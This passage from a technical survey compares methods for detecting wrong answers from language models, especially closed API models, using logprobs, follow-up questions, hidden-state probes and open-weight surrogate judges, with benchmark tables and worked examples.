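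The results for closed models are also weaker. On the same two datasets, QueRE's AUROC for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini was between 0.68 and 0.71, and semantic entropy did slightly better for both models on Natural Questions. For GPT-4o-mini, QueRE clearly outperformed semantic entropy on maths problems (0.73 vs. 0.55) and programming problems (0.79 vs. 0.56). It is unclear why QueRE works so much better on Llama 3 than on GPT models for open-ended questions. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a probe would do better on the GPT models.

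QueRE's classifier is easier to reuse than a hidden-state probe. Hidden states aren't comparable across models, but QueRE uses the same follow-up questions for every model. A classifier trained on the 8B model's replies had an AUROC of 0.83 on the 70B model. With the 70B model, a classifier trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.90 on Natural Questions, while the hidden-state probe fell to 0.49. This could save API customers some retraining when a provider replaces a model, but Sam and colleagues tested transfer between models only within the Llama 3 family.

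### Using logprobs

When an API returns logprobs, they come with the answer, so a score based on them needs no extra calls. The simplest is the sequence probability, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90, its sequence probability is 0.51. Longer answers nearly always have lower products, so detectors usually average the logprobs instead:

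average negative logprob = −(1/T) Σ log p_t

Here T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t. For the three-token answer, the average is 0.22. Perplexity is e raised to this average, which gives 1.25. A higher perplexity means that the model assigned lower probabilities to the tokens in its answer.

Averaging over a sentence's tokens can hide a single doubtful one. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, a year, has 0.3, the sentence's perplexity is 1.14. A sentence with ten tokens at 0.85 each has a perplexity of 1.18, so it ranks as riskier even though the first sentence contains the doubtful fact. A user can avoid this by looking only at the tokens that state the answer, such as names and numbers.

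Token entropy uses the probabilities of the alternatives as well as that of the chosen token. At each position it is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. For three candidates, H is 0.23 if their probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and 0.90 if they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A user who sees only the top 20 tokens can treat the rest as a single token with the leftover probability. The result is never higher than the true entropy and is close to it when the top 20 cover nearly all the probability.

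Unusual wording still affects all of these scores. Self-evaluation partly avoids this problem with one extra call. The user shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the verdict as the score. Unlike perplexity, this score is about the claim rather than its wording. In OpenHalDet, self-evaluation used an average of 68 extra tokens per answer because the model could write a little before its verdict.

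Some methods combine logprobs with sampling. One of them, length-normalised entropy, averages the negative logprobs of five sampled answers. Its average AUROC was 0.66, slightly lower than the 0.68 for perplexity, which needs only the original answer. The extra samples therefore added cost without improving the average result, although they helped on one of the four models.

### How these methods compare with probes

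Li and colleagues generated one set of answers for each model and dataset and ran all the detectors on it, so differences in the answers don't affect the comparison. The datasets cover question answering, summarisation, maths, science, code, tool use and reading in several languages. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with reference answers, and they left out the cases where the model had declined to answer. These are the AUROC scores for some of the detectors, averaged over the datasets:

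| Detector | Needs | Extra calls | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Lexical similarity | Text | 5 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | Text | 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | Text | 5 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
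| Semantic entropy | Text, logprobs | 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | Logprobs | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Self-evaluation | Logprobs | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MIND | Activations | 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

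MIND, like SAPLMA, is a small neural network that reads hidden states. The linear probe is the benchmark's version of the semantic entropy probe. According to the implementation notes, it is a logistic regression trained on the labels "correct" and "hallucination", so it is a standard linear probe.

The best text-only detector was 6 to 7 points behind the best probe on the two Llama models and 13 points behind on the two Qwen models. Logprobs help mostly on the Qwen models, where self-evaluation with logprobs narrows the gap to 4 or 5 points. A user with only text could ask the model to judge its answer several times and use the share of "correct" replies, but the benchmark didn't test this.

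The probes had a big advantage because they trained on 60% of each dataset and then judged answers from the same dataset, while the text and logprob methods in the table had no training. Part of the gap therefore comes from labelled data, and a closed-model user with such data could use it too, for example with follow-up questions. The benchmark also didn't test how well the probes do on unfamiliar questions.

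White-box access doesn't guarantee a good detector. The benchmark's linear probe did no better on average than perplexity, and on Qwen3-8B it was 10 points behind self-evaluation. This conflicts with Srey and colleagues' finding that more elaborate classifiers added little over linear ones. One possible reason is that the probe by default reads the last layer saved instead of searching for the best one.

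Li and colleagues' result for semantic entropy is surprisingly low, since Deng and colleagues measured about 0.75. This may be partly because Li and colleagues used five samples instead of the typical ten, and a different model to decide which answers mean the same thing. The type of question also matters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71–0.79 on TriviaQA but 0.50–0.55 on GSM8K maths problems. Two worked solutions can reach the same result by different steps, so a check for matching meaning may put them in separate groups.

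#### Differences between tasks

The gap between probes and other detectors depends heavily on the task. It can disappear for trivia questions. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT and the best probe both had an AUROC of 0.92. The gap is large for tool use, where the model has to choose a software tool and write the correct call. The probe MIND had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.92, while the best text-only detector for each model had between 0.69 and 0.79. On summaries of news articles, no detector got above 0.70.

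White-box detectors did worse than self-evaluation in a few results. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.78 for the best white-box detector. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the researchers tested on a fifth of each dataset, so this result depends on about 33 answers.

They also ran seven of the datasets on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The best white-box detector was ahead on all seven, by 13 points on SQuAD, 10 on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 8 on HumanEval and 3 on HaluEval. Its lead was between 0 and 1.5 points on a set of science questions, a second set of programming problems and TriviaQA. Picking the best of several detectors after seeing the results makes both kinds of detector look better than they would in practice, since a user has to choose one in advance.

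#### When labelled answers are scarce

Output-based methods can beat probes when there is little training data. To measure computing requirements, Li and colleagues ran the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with at most 100 questions from each of four datasets, which left about 60 for training a probe and 20 for testing. The probes SAPLMA and MIND had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.63, while the output-based methods did better, with 0.77 for perplexity and 0.79 for SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore. Results from test sets of 20 answers are unreliable, but a probe would plausibly do badly with so few training examples. Srey and colleagues found that probes needed 128 to 256. Someone with no labelled answers may do better with an output-based method even if they have full access to the model.

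The benchmark includes only open models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. Its results therefore give a rough idea of what users of closed models lose, but the loss could be larger or smaller for a leading closed model.

### What logprobs reveal about the hidden state

Logprobs and hidden states are more closely related than this comparison suggests. The model computes its logits by multiplying the final hidden state h by a matrix W:

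ℓ = W·h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. For Llama 2 7B, that is 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. (Most models rescale the final hidden state just before this step, and h here means the rescaled version.)

Suppose W has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. Then the logits determine h completely:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀℓ

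Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. A linear probe on the final layer computes w·h + b, and replacing h with this expression gives

w·h + b = v·ℓ + b, where v = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w

A linear classifier on the full list of logits can compute anything that a linear probe can compute from the final hidden state. It needs one weight per token in the vocabulary instead of one per number in the hidden state.

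Here is a toy case with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let h = (2, 1). The logits are

ℓ = (2, 1, 3)

Suppose the probe computes h₁ + h₂, which is 3. The same number comes from the logits as

2ℓ₃ − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ = 6 − 2 − 1 = 3

An API returns logprobs instead of logits. To get them, softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, here log(e² + e¹ + e³) ≈ 3.41, so the logprobs are −1.41, −2.41 and −0.41. The formula still works:

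2(−0.41) − (−1.41) − (−2.41) = 3.00

The constant cancels because the weights 2, −1 and −1 add up to zero. The simpler formula ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ also gives 3 from the logits but fails with logprobs, because its weights add up to 2. Weights that add up to zero exist for every linear probe as long as no weighted sum of the columns of W is a column of all ones.

Now suppose the API returns only the top two tokens, which are the third and the first. Their logprobs differ by −0.41 − (−1.41) = 1, which equals ℓ₃ − ℓ₁ = (h₁ + h₂) − h₁ = h₂, so the difference reveals h₂ but not h₁. With only three tokens, we can still recover h₁, because the missing probability must belong to the second token. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of missing tokens share the leftover probability, so we can infer very little about any one of them.

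#### Evidence from full lists of logits

Sam and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier on Llama 3, one trained on the logits for the whole vocabulary and one on the hidden state. On datasets with fixed answer options, their AUROCs were usually within about a point of each other. For the 8B model, for example, the AUROC was 0.78 with logits and 0.79 with hidden states on a set of yes/no questions, and 0.97 and 0.98 on a hate speech dataset. On Natural Questions, the hidden-state classifier scored 5 to 9 points higher. The logit classifier can do worse even if the logits contain the same information, because it has many more weights and is harder to fit on limited data.

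#### Why this doesn't give API users a probe

The main obstacle is that APIs return logprobs for only the most likely tokens, which are far too few to determine the hidden state. These tokens also change with the question. They may be city names for one question and years for the next, so each list measures different aspects of the hidden state, but a classifier needs the same measurement every time. Providers have a reason to keep the list short, because full logits would make parts of the model easier to copy.

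The other obstacle is that many probes read a middle layer. The layers between it and the output aren't linear, so the formula above doesn't apply. Some information in the middle layer may also never reach the logits, because choosing the next token doesn't require it.

### A simulated top-20 API

In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple measured how much information remains in a cut-off list. They used three open-weight models that take images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and LLaVA-v1.6 7B. They showed each model an image and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" The images included computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, ordinary photographs, and blurred and noisy copies.

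They then trained probes to predict attributes of the image, such as the object's colour, from three sources: the hidden state that the model used to choose its one-word reply, the highest logits, and a simulated API that shows only the 20 highest logits for each question. In the simulation, they kept a fixed set of tokens and replaced each missing logit with the smallest visible one. The probes weren't trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct, so the study tests how much information about the input the logits contain and doesn't measure uncertainty.

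These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the computer-generated scenes. The first three columns give accuracy (higher is better) and the last two give error (lower is better):

| Probe reads | Object's colour | Object's shape | Object's size | Noise level | Number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
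| Simulated top-20 API | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1.55 |
| About 70 logits | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The probe predicted the object's colour as well from the logits of about 70 fixed tokens as from the hidden state. With the simulated API, its accuracy was 0.48, well above guessing but far below the 0.85 it reached from the hidden state. For the other two models, accuracy fell from 0.78 with the hidden state to 0.36 with the simulated API for Llama, and from 0.81 to 0.56 for LLaVA.

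Accuracy fell the most for details unrelated to the question. In the photographs, the researchers tried to predict whether a person was present when the question was about something else. Accuracy was 0.93 to 0.94 with the hidden state and 0.90 to 0.92 with a list of several hundred logits, but only 0.58 to 0.62 with the simulated API. Guessing would give 0.50.

The middle layers mattered less than the cut-off. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the best hidden state always came from a middle layer, but the last layer was typically about as good. This may not hold for correctness, which is a different kind of property from the colour of a sphere.

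The noise level is the attribute closest to uncertainty, because the models switched from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no" more often as the images got noisier. The simulated API preserved most of this information. The error in predicting the noise level from its output was 0.08 for Qwen, 0.14 for Llama and 0.21 for LLaVA, compared with 1.00 for always guessing the average. This is encouraging for customers whose API returns 20 logprobs, since the details that a short list loses seem to be mainly the ones that don't affect the answer. But a very noisy image is an obvious reason for doubt, and a false belief learned in training may leave no such trace in the logprobs.

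## Can an open-weight model judge a closed model's answers?

An open-weight model can often detect another model's wrong answers from only the text of the question and answer. Customers of a closed API can therefore use one as a surrogate. They can run the closed model's finished answers through the surrogate and fit a probe to the surrogate's hidden states, or they can fine-tune the surrogate on graded past answers from the closed model to produce a correctness model. The main studies tested these methods on open-weight models and on a set of answers that includes some from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but none tested a closed frontier model of 2026.

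### Probing the surrogate

Unlike the copy in the replay method, a surrogate is a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Its hidden states reflect how it processes the answer, which may differ from how the closed model produced it. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detectors and benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn researchers not to treat the two as equivalent.

*CORTEX* (2026) applies the idea to closed models that answer questions from reference documents. The general procedure goes like this:

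1. Save the question, the closed model's answer and any document that the answer should be based on.
2. Put them into one text and split it with the surrogate's own tokenizer. How the closed model split the text doesn't matter.
3. Run the text once through the surrogate, without generating anything, and save the hidden states of the answer's tokens.
4. Feed these into a probe that was fitted on answers labelled right or wrong.

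Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, use the standard linear probe on the average of the hidden states at a middle layer:

p = σ(w·h̄ + b), where h̄ = (1/T) Σ h_t

T is the number of tokens in the answer. For example, a three-token answer might have the toy hidden states (1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 1), which average to (1, 1). With w = (0.5, −1.5) and b = 0.2, the sum is −0.8 and p is 0.31, so the document probably doesn't support the answer.

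Asking the surrogate directly for a verdict gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than reading its hidden states, for each of the four models tested. The probe had the advantage of labelled training data, which may explain part of the gap. The probe initially overfit, with an AUROC between 0.087 and 0.202 higher on its training data than on new data. Averaging over the answer's tokens, choosing a middle layer and limiting how closely the probe could fit its training examples reduced that difference to about 0.01.

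### Checking answers against a document

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) make the most optimistic claims for surrogates in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*. They used seven surrogates with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each one a source document, a question and an answer, and a classifier then predicted whether the answer was faithful to the document.

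The classifier uses 18 kinds of measurement instead of the hidden states themselves, and most of its inputs concern attention. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. The idea is that many heads draw heavily on the document when the surrogate reads a faithful answer, and less when the answer is made up. Other measurements include the size of the hidden states at each layer, the surrogate's perplexity and the number of words the answer shares with the document.

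Singh, Paudel and Roy gathered 72,135 labelled samples from five datasets and used 70% of them to train a classifier that combines four standard ones. They also trained a version only on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote from source documents.

On held-out RAGTruth answers, the best classifier for each surrogate had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84. The 0.5B surrogate reached 0.825 and the 9B one 0.836, so size made little difference. The comparison detector, *ReDeEP* (2024), uses the internals of the model that wrote the answer and had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.75. If these results are taken at face value, someone with a laptop and no access to the generator can do better than someone with white-box access.

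I wouldn't take it at face value, because the comparison is lopsided.

 

*ReDeEP* combines two scores, one for how much the generator draws on the document and one for how much it relies on what it learned in training, while the surrogate's classifier had between 491 and 2,135 inputs per answer and was trained on more than 10,000 labelled RAGTruth answers. The two results presumably also come from different sets of answers, since a detector that works inside the generator can't run on GPT-4. The methods were about level on F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated with the share of hallucinated answers that get flagged. The best surrogate scored 0.717 and *ReDeEP* 0.713, and five of the seven surrogates scored lower than *ReDeEP*.

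The classifier also uses inputs that don't come from the surrogate's activations. One is the score of another hallucination detector, Vectara's HHEM-2.1, and two others compare the length and wording of the answer with those of the document. Singh and colleagues point out that attention measurements account for over 88% of the importance in one of their four classifiers. But for Qwen2.5-7B, those measurements make up 1,568 of the 1,647 inputs, or 95%, so a high share would be expected anyway. A better test would be to remove the HHEM score and see how far the AUROC falls.

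The reported AUROC of about 0.85 on GPT-4's answers, the result that matters most to users of closed models, is unreliable because the processed dataset doesn't record which model wrote each answer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that they split the test answers into "synthetic groupings" of 377 each, so the group labeled GPT-4 may contain answers from any of the six models. RAGTruth does include GPT-4's answers, so the overall result covers some text from closed models, but the study doesn't show how well the method works on that text.

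Results on other datasets varied a lot. On HaluEval, every surrogate had an AUROC of at least 0.997, which mostly shows that the dataset is easy. Belikova and Rykov classify HaluEval as synthetic, because its creators had a model write the hallucinated answers, and caution that results on such data may not carry over to natural errors. On LLM-AggreFact, which the classifiers had never seen, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and hallucinated answers) was between 67% and 70%. MiniCheck-FT5, a model built for checking claims against documents, gets 75%. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to document length, since they cut documents to 1,200 characters in training and those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. They expect retraining to shrink the gap to between one and three points, but haven't shown it. For now, anyone checking answers against documents should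 probably try MiniCheck first, since it also needs only text.

All of this concerns faithfulness, meaning whether a given text supports the answer, rather than factuality, meaning whether the answer is true. If a document gives a bridge's opening date as 1932 and the answer gives 1923, a small model can detect the mismatch without having learned anything about bridges. Without a document, the surrogate must have learned the date or detect some other sign that the answer is wrong. Users can sometimes turn a factuality check into a faithfulness check by finding a relevant document and giving it to the surrogate, but this only works if such a document exists and is correct.

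### Finding invented facts without a document

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested surrogate models on factual recall in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Five open-weight models wrote long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet with web search labelled each name, date, citation and similar item as supported or not. The labels are noisy. They matched a human annotator's on 84% of 50 items, and in a separate test the labelling process found 729 of 904 planted errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

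Their probe gives every token a score, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens. If the tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the item scores 0.8. They trained the probe together with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's layers and so change its hidden states. The adapters can also change the model's answers, which is a drawback for a provider but doesn't matter for a surrogate that only judges another model's answers.

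Each probe had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90 on text from its own model, and typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text from the other four models. Probes on larger models did better, but those models also had more adapter weights to train, so greater knowledge may not be the only reason. All the probes did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because a large model can state correct facts that a smaller one doesn't know and so can't recognise as correct.

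Even the best probes, judging their own model's text, found only about 70% of the invented items at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. If an answer contained 50 names and dates, five of them invented, such a probe would find three or four of the invented ones and wrongly flag four or five of the real ones. That would help a user decide what to look up, but the user couldn't safely delete everything the probe flagged.

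Training data from one model also worked for another. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's labelled text as on Mistral's own, with a difference of at most 0.02. Obeso and colleagues published their labelled data, so a user could train a surrogate on it and apply that surrogate to a closed model's text, though they didn't try this.

### Learning from a graded record

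Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, showed that a correctness model, which is trained on answers graded right or wrong, can judge answers from a model other than the one it was built on. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers and tested them on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Mistral 7B was better than LLaMA-2 7B at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct. They proposed using one strong open model to judge closed models behind APIs, but their main experiments covered only open-weight models.

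One experiment tested what the fine-tuned models had learned. The grades in the training data stayed the same, but the answers were replaced with wrong ones, so a model could learn only which questions tend to be answered incorrectly. A model trained this way still did about as well as a probe on frozen hidden states, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. So the fine-tuned models rely partly on the difficulty of the question and partly on judging the answer itself.

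Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, extended this to many target models at once. Their method would work like this for a closed model:

1. Ask the model thousands of questions with known answers and save its replies.
2. Grade each reply as right or wrong, using people or another model that can see the answer key.
3. Fine-tune the surrogate on prompts that contain the target's name, the question, the reply and the grade, written as "yes" or "no".
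4. For a new reply, use the same prompt without the grade and take the surrogate's probability of "yes" as the confidence.

This method needs an open-weight surrogate because the user has to fine-tune it and get exact probabilities from it. It doesn't read the surrogate's hidden states.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded MMLU answers from eight open-weight models, roughly 10,000 from each. They then tested it on answers from two models that weren't in the training data. For comparison, they fine-tuned a separate Qwen3-8B on each of those two models' answers, and they also had each of the two models evaluate its own answers.

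| Confidence from | Phi-3-mini AUROC | Phi-3-mini ECE | Qwen3-32B AUROC | Qwen3-32B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself, untrained | 0.643 | 0.042 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Surrogate trained on eight other models | 0.876 | 0.017 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

The surrogate not trained on the target did as well as the one that was, or slightly better. This is encouraging for users of closed models, but neither target closely resembles a closed frontier model. Phi-3-mini is smaller than the surrogate, and Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the surrogate.

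The surrogate appears to have learned mostly how to judge answers and which questions are hard for language models in general, and less about the failures of a specific model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the general correctness model had an AUROC of 0.78 when it saw only the question, 0.85 when it also saw which option the model chose, and 0.89 when it saw the whole reply. When it saw the question and the chosen option, leaving out the target's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

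New kinds of question caused more trouble than new models. The surrogate trained on MMLU ranked answers to TriviaQA as well as one trained on TriviaQA (both had an AUROC of 0.896), but its percentages were less accurate, with an ECE of 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating with 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, cut the ECE to 0.031.

### Does a model judge its own answers best?

If a model had special knowledge of when it is wrong, it should beat other models at judging its own answers. Xiao and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own correctness and each other's. In one version the judge saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the reply. These are the AUROC scores:

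| Judge | Wrote the answers | Question only | Question and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |

With only the question, the two judges were about equally good at predicting Llama's correctness, and Qwen was three AUROC points better than the other judge at predicting its own. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the judges' accuracy was nearly identical in this setting, but that is weak evidence because Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU right. A judge that always predicted "correct" would be 83.5% accurate, which is higher than either trained judge (82.8% and 83.1%), so the AUROC scores are more informative.

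With the reply included, Qwen was the better judge of both models' answers, and its lead was larger on Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. They found a similar pattern without any training. Of five small models, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, including its own. For this kind of judgement, a model's knowledge seems to matter more than whether it wrote the answer.

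These judges gave their verdicts as output, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hidden-state probe on the target would add anything. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding a model's hidden states to a strong set of output-based signals raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

### Stronger models are harder to judge

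The advantage of a knowledgeable judge is bad news for users of closed models, because the best open-weight models generally know less than the best closed ones. The user is in Llama's position, judging Qwen. The results for the eight models in the training set give some idea of how much this matters. Here is the AUROC of the Qwen3-8B correctness model on targets of different sizes, with a separate version for each dataset:

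| Target model | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.894 | 0.944 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.844 | 0.912 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.891 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.849 | 0.819 |

The AUROC fell by about five points from the smallest Qwen target to the largest, and by four to nine points between the two Llama models. Obeso and colleagues found a similar pattern with hidden-state probes. The decline is gradual, and an 8B surrogate can still judge a model nine times its size fairly well. The surrogate did far better than Llama 3 70B's own untrained self-evaluation, which had an AUROC of 0.584 on MMLU. But a closed frontier model is further from the surrogate than any of these targets, and the decline could continue or get steeper.

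### What a user needs

Grading the answers is usually the most work. Kapoor and colleagues found that 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000, but their models got at most about half of the open-ended questions right, so those 1,000 answers included roughly 500 or more errors. If a closed model gets 95% right, 1,000 answers contain only about 50 errors, and the user would have to grade about 10,000 to collect 500. Choosing harder questions reduces the grading but makes the confidence scores too low for everyday questions. The user can correct this by recalibrating on a random sample of real questions.

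Another model can do the grading if there is an answer key. Without a key, the user needs experts or an automated search like the one Obeso and colleagues used, and the search introduces its own errors. A user with no graded answers can still sample several replies and compare them.

Modest hardware is enough, since Qwen3-8B takes about 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. The correctness model took about 0.125 seconds per answer, so it could judge 10,000 answers in about 21 minutes. Fine-tuning takes longer, and Kapoor and colleagues needed one to three GPU-days for each run with their full training set.

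Users who don't want to fine-tune anything can store the graded answers in a database, look up the five most similar ones for each new answer, and include them in the judge's prompt. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, this raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU answers from 0.83 to 0.86. It didn't help when the judge was Qwen3-8B. The method was also about 20 times slower than the correctness model, because the judge has to write out its reasoning, and the ECE stayed at about 0.10.

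The surrogate needs to be rechecked each time the closed model is updated, because a new version may make different mistakes. A provider can also change a model without changing the name that customers use to call it. It makes sense to keep a fixed set of several hundred graded questions, send them to each new version, and check the surrogate's AUROC and ECE on the replies. If only the ECE has worsened, recalibration should be enough. If the AUROC has dropped, the user needs to grade more answers and refit the probe or correctness model. The results on unseen models suggest that the surrogate would often still rank answers well after an update, but none of these studies followed a closed model from one version to the next.

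Customers can test a surrogate on a current closed model, since this takes only the model's replies and someone to grade them. The replies must include enough errors for a reliable result. With 50 errors among 1,000 answers, a measured AUROC of 0.85 is uncertain by about 0.07 either way, which is more than most of the differences between methods in these studies.

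## What does a model's own hidden state reveal that another model cannot?

How much users of closed models lose without access to activations depends on what a hidden-state probe detects. If it mainly detects that a question is hard, users can run it on an open-weight surrogate, because any capable model's hidden states will work. If it detects that the closed model itself failed to recall a fact, it needs that model's own hidden states, which only the provider can read.

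Suppose a user asks who designed a small Norwegian lighthouse. Any language model's hidden states may show that the question concerns an obscure building, which makes a wrong answer likely. Whether the closed model learned the designer's name depends on its own training, and a surrogate's hidden states only roughly indicate that. But the evidence so far supports using a surrogate, since Xiao and colleagues found that two large models predicted each other's correctness from the question about as well as they predicted their own.

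### Hard questions

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of probes' success comes from information in the question. They used a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. The classifier's only input was an embedding of the question from sBERT, a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters. sBERT had no access to Llama and is too small to store many facts, yet the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

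If Llama does better on science than on history, the topic alone predicts errors. Question format can also help predict them, because yes/no questions are easier to get right by luck. Answer keys can also have gaps. One dataset accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so it counts other correct answers as wrong, and a classifier can learn which topics have such gaps.

Seo and colleagues subtract an embedding model's AUROC from that of a probe on Llama's hidden states and attribute the difference to information about Llama itself. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the probe scored 0.89 and the embedding model 0.83, a difference of 0.06. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, and the difference rose to 0.13. Across all their versions of the datasets, the difference for Llama ranged from 0.06 to 0.18.

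The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information are additive. It probably also overstates how much information is specific to Llama, because a tiny embedding model may miss signs of difficulty that any larger model would pick up, such as how obscure a person is. A fairer comparison would use another language model of similar size.

### Failed recall

Another objection is that probes detect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago. A strong learned link between the two can help a model correctly complete a sentence about where Obama studied, but it can also lead the model to say wrongly that he was born there. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston is guessing when it gives Portland as her birthplace.

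To separate these kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, of which it got 3,506 right. For each error, they blocked the attention heads from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as a false association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and otherwise as a guess. This gave 1,406 false associations and 7,381 guesses. These are the AUROC scores for telling each kind of error from correct answers:

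| Detector | Guesses | False associations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The page views detected guesses nearly as well as the probe did, even though they don't come from Llama. So outsiders can partly predict when a model will fail to recall a fact, because models tend to recall little about people whom few readers look up. The probe was the only one of the three methods to beat chance on false associations, but its score of 0.69 is too low to rely on. These errors matter in practice because they occur mostly with popular subjects. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, they made up 14% of all answers and almost 30% of errors.

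If a surrogate model has learned that Obama was born in Honolulu and it processes a finished answer that gets his birthplace wrong, its hidden states might reveal the error better than those of the model that wrote the answer.

### Comparing a model with its peers

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the comparison that the argument needs. Their targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. The procedure was as follows:

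1. Each model answered questions from five datasets, and the researchers marked the answers right or wrong. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge. MATH and GSM1K test mathematics.
2. They ran each question through all three models and an embedding model with 8 billion parameters, and saved the hidden state of the question's last token at every fifth layer.
3. For each target, they trained a linear probe on its own hidden states and separate probes on the hidden states of the others. Every probe had the same job, which was to predict whether the target would answer correctly.
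4. They subtracted the best peer probe's AUROC from that of the target's own probe, using averages over the layers.

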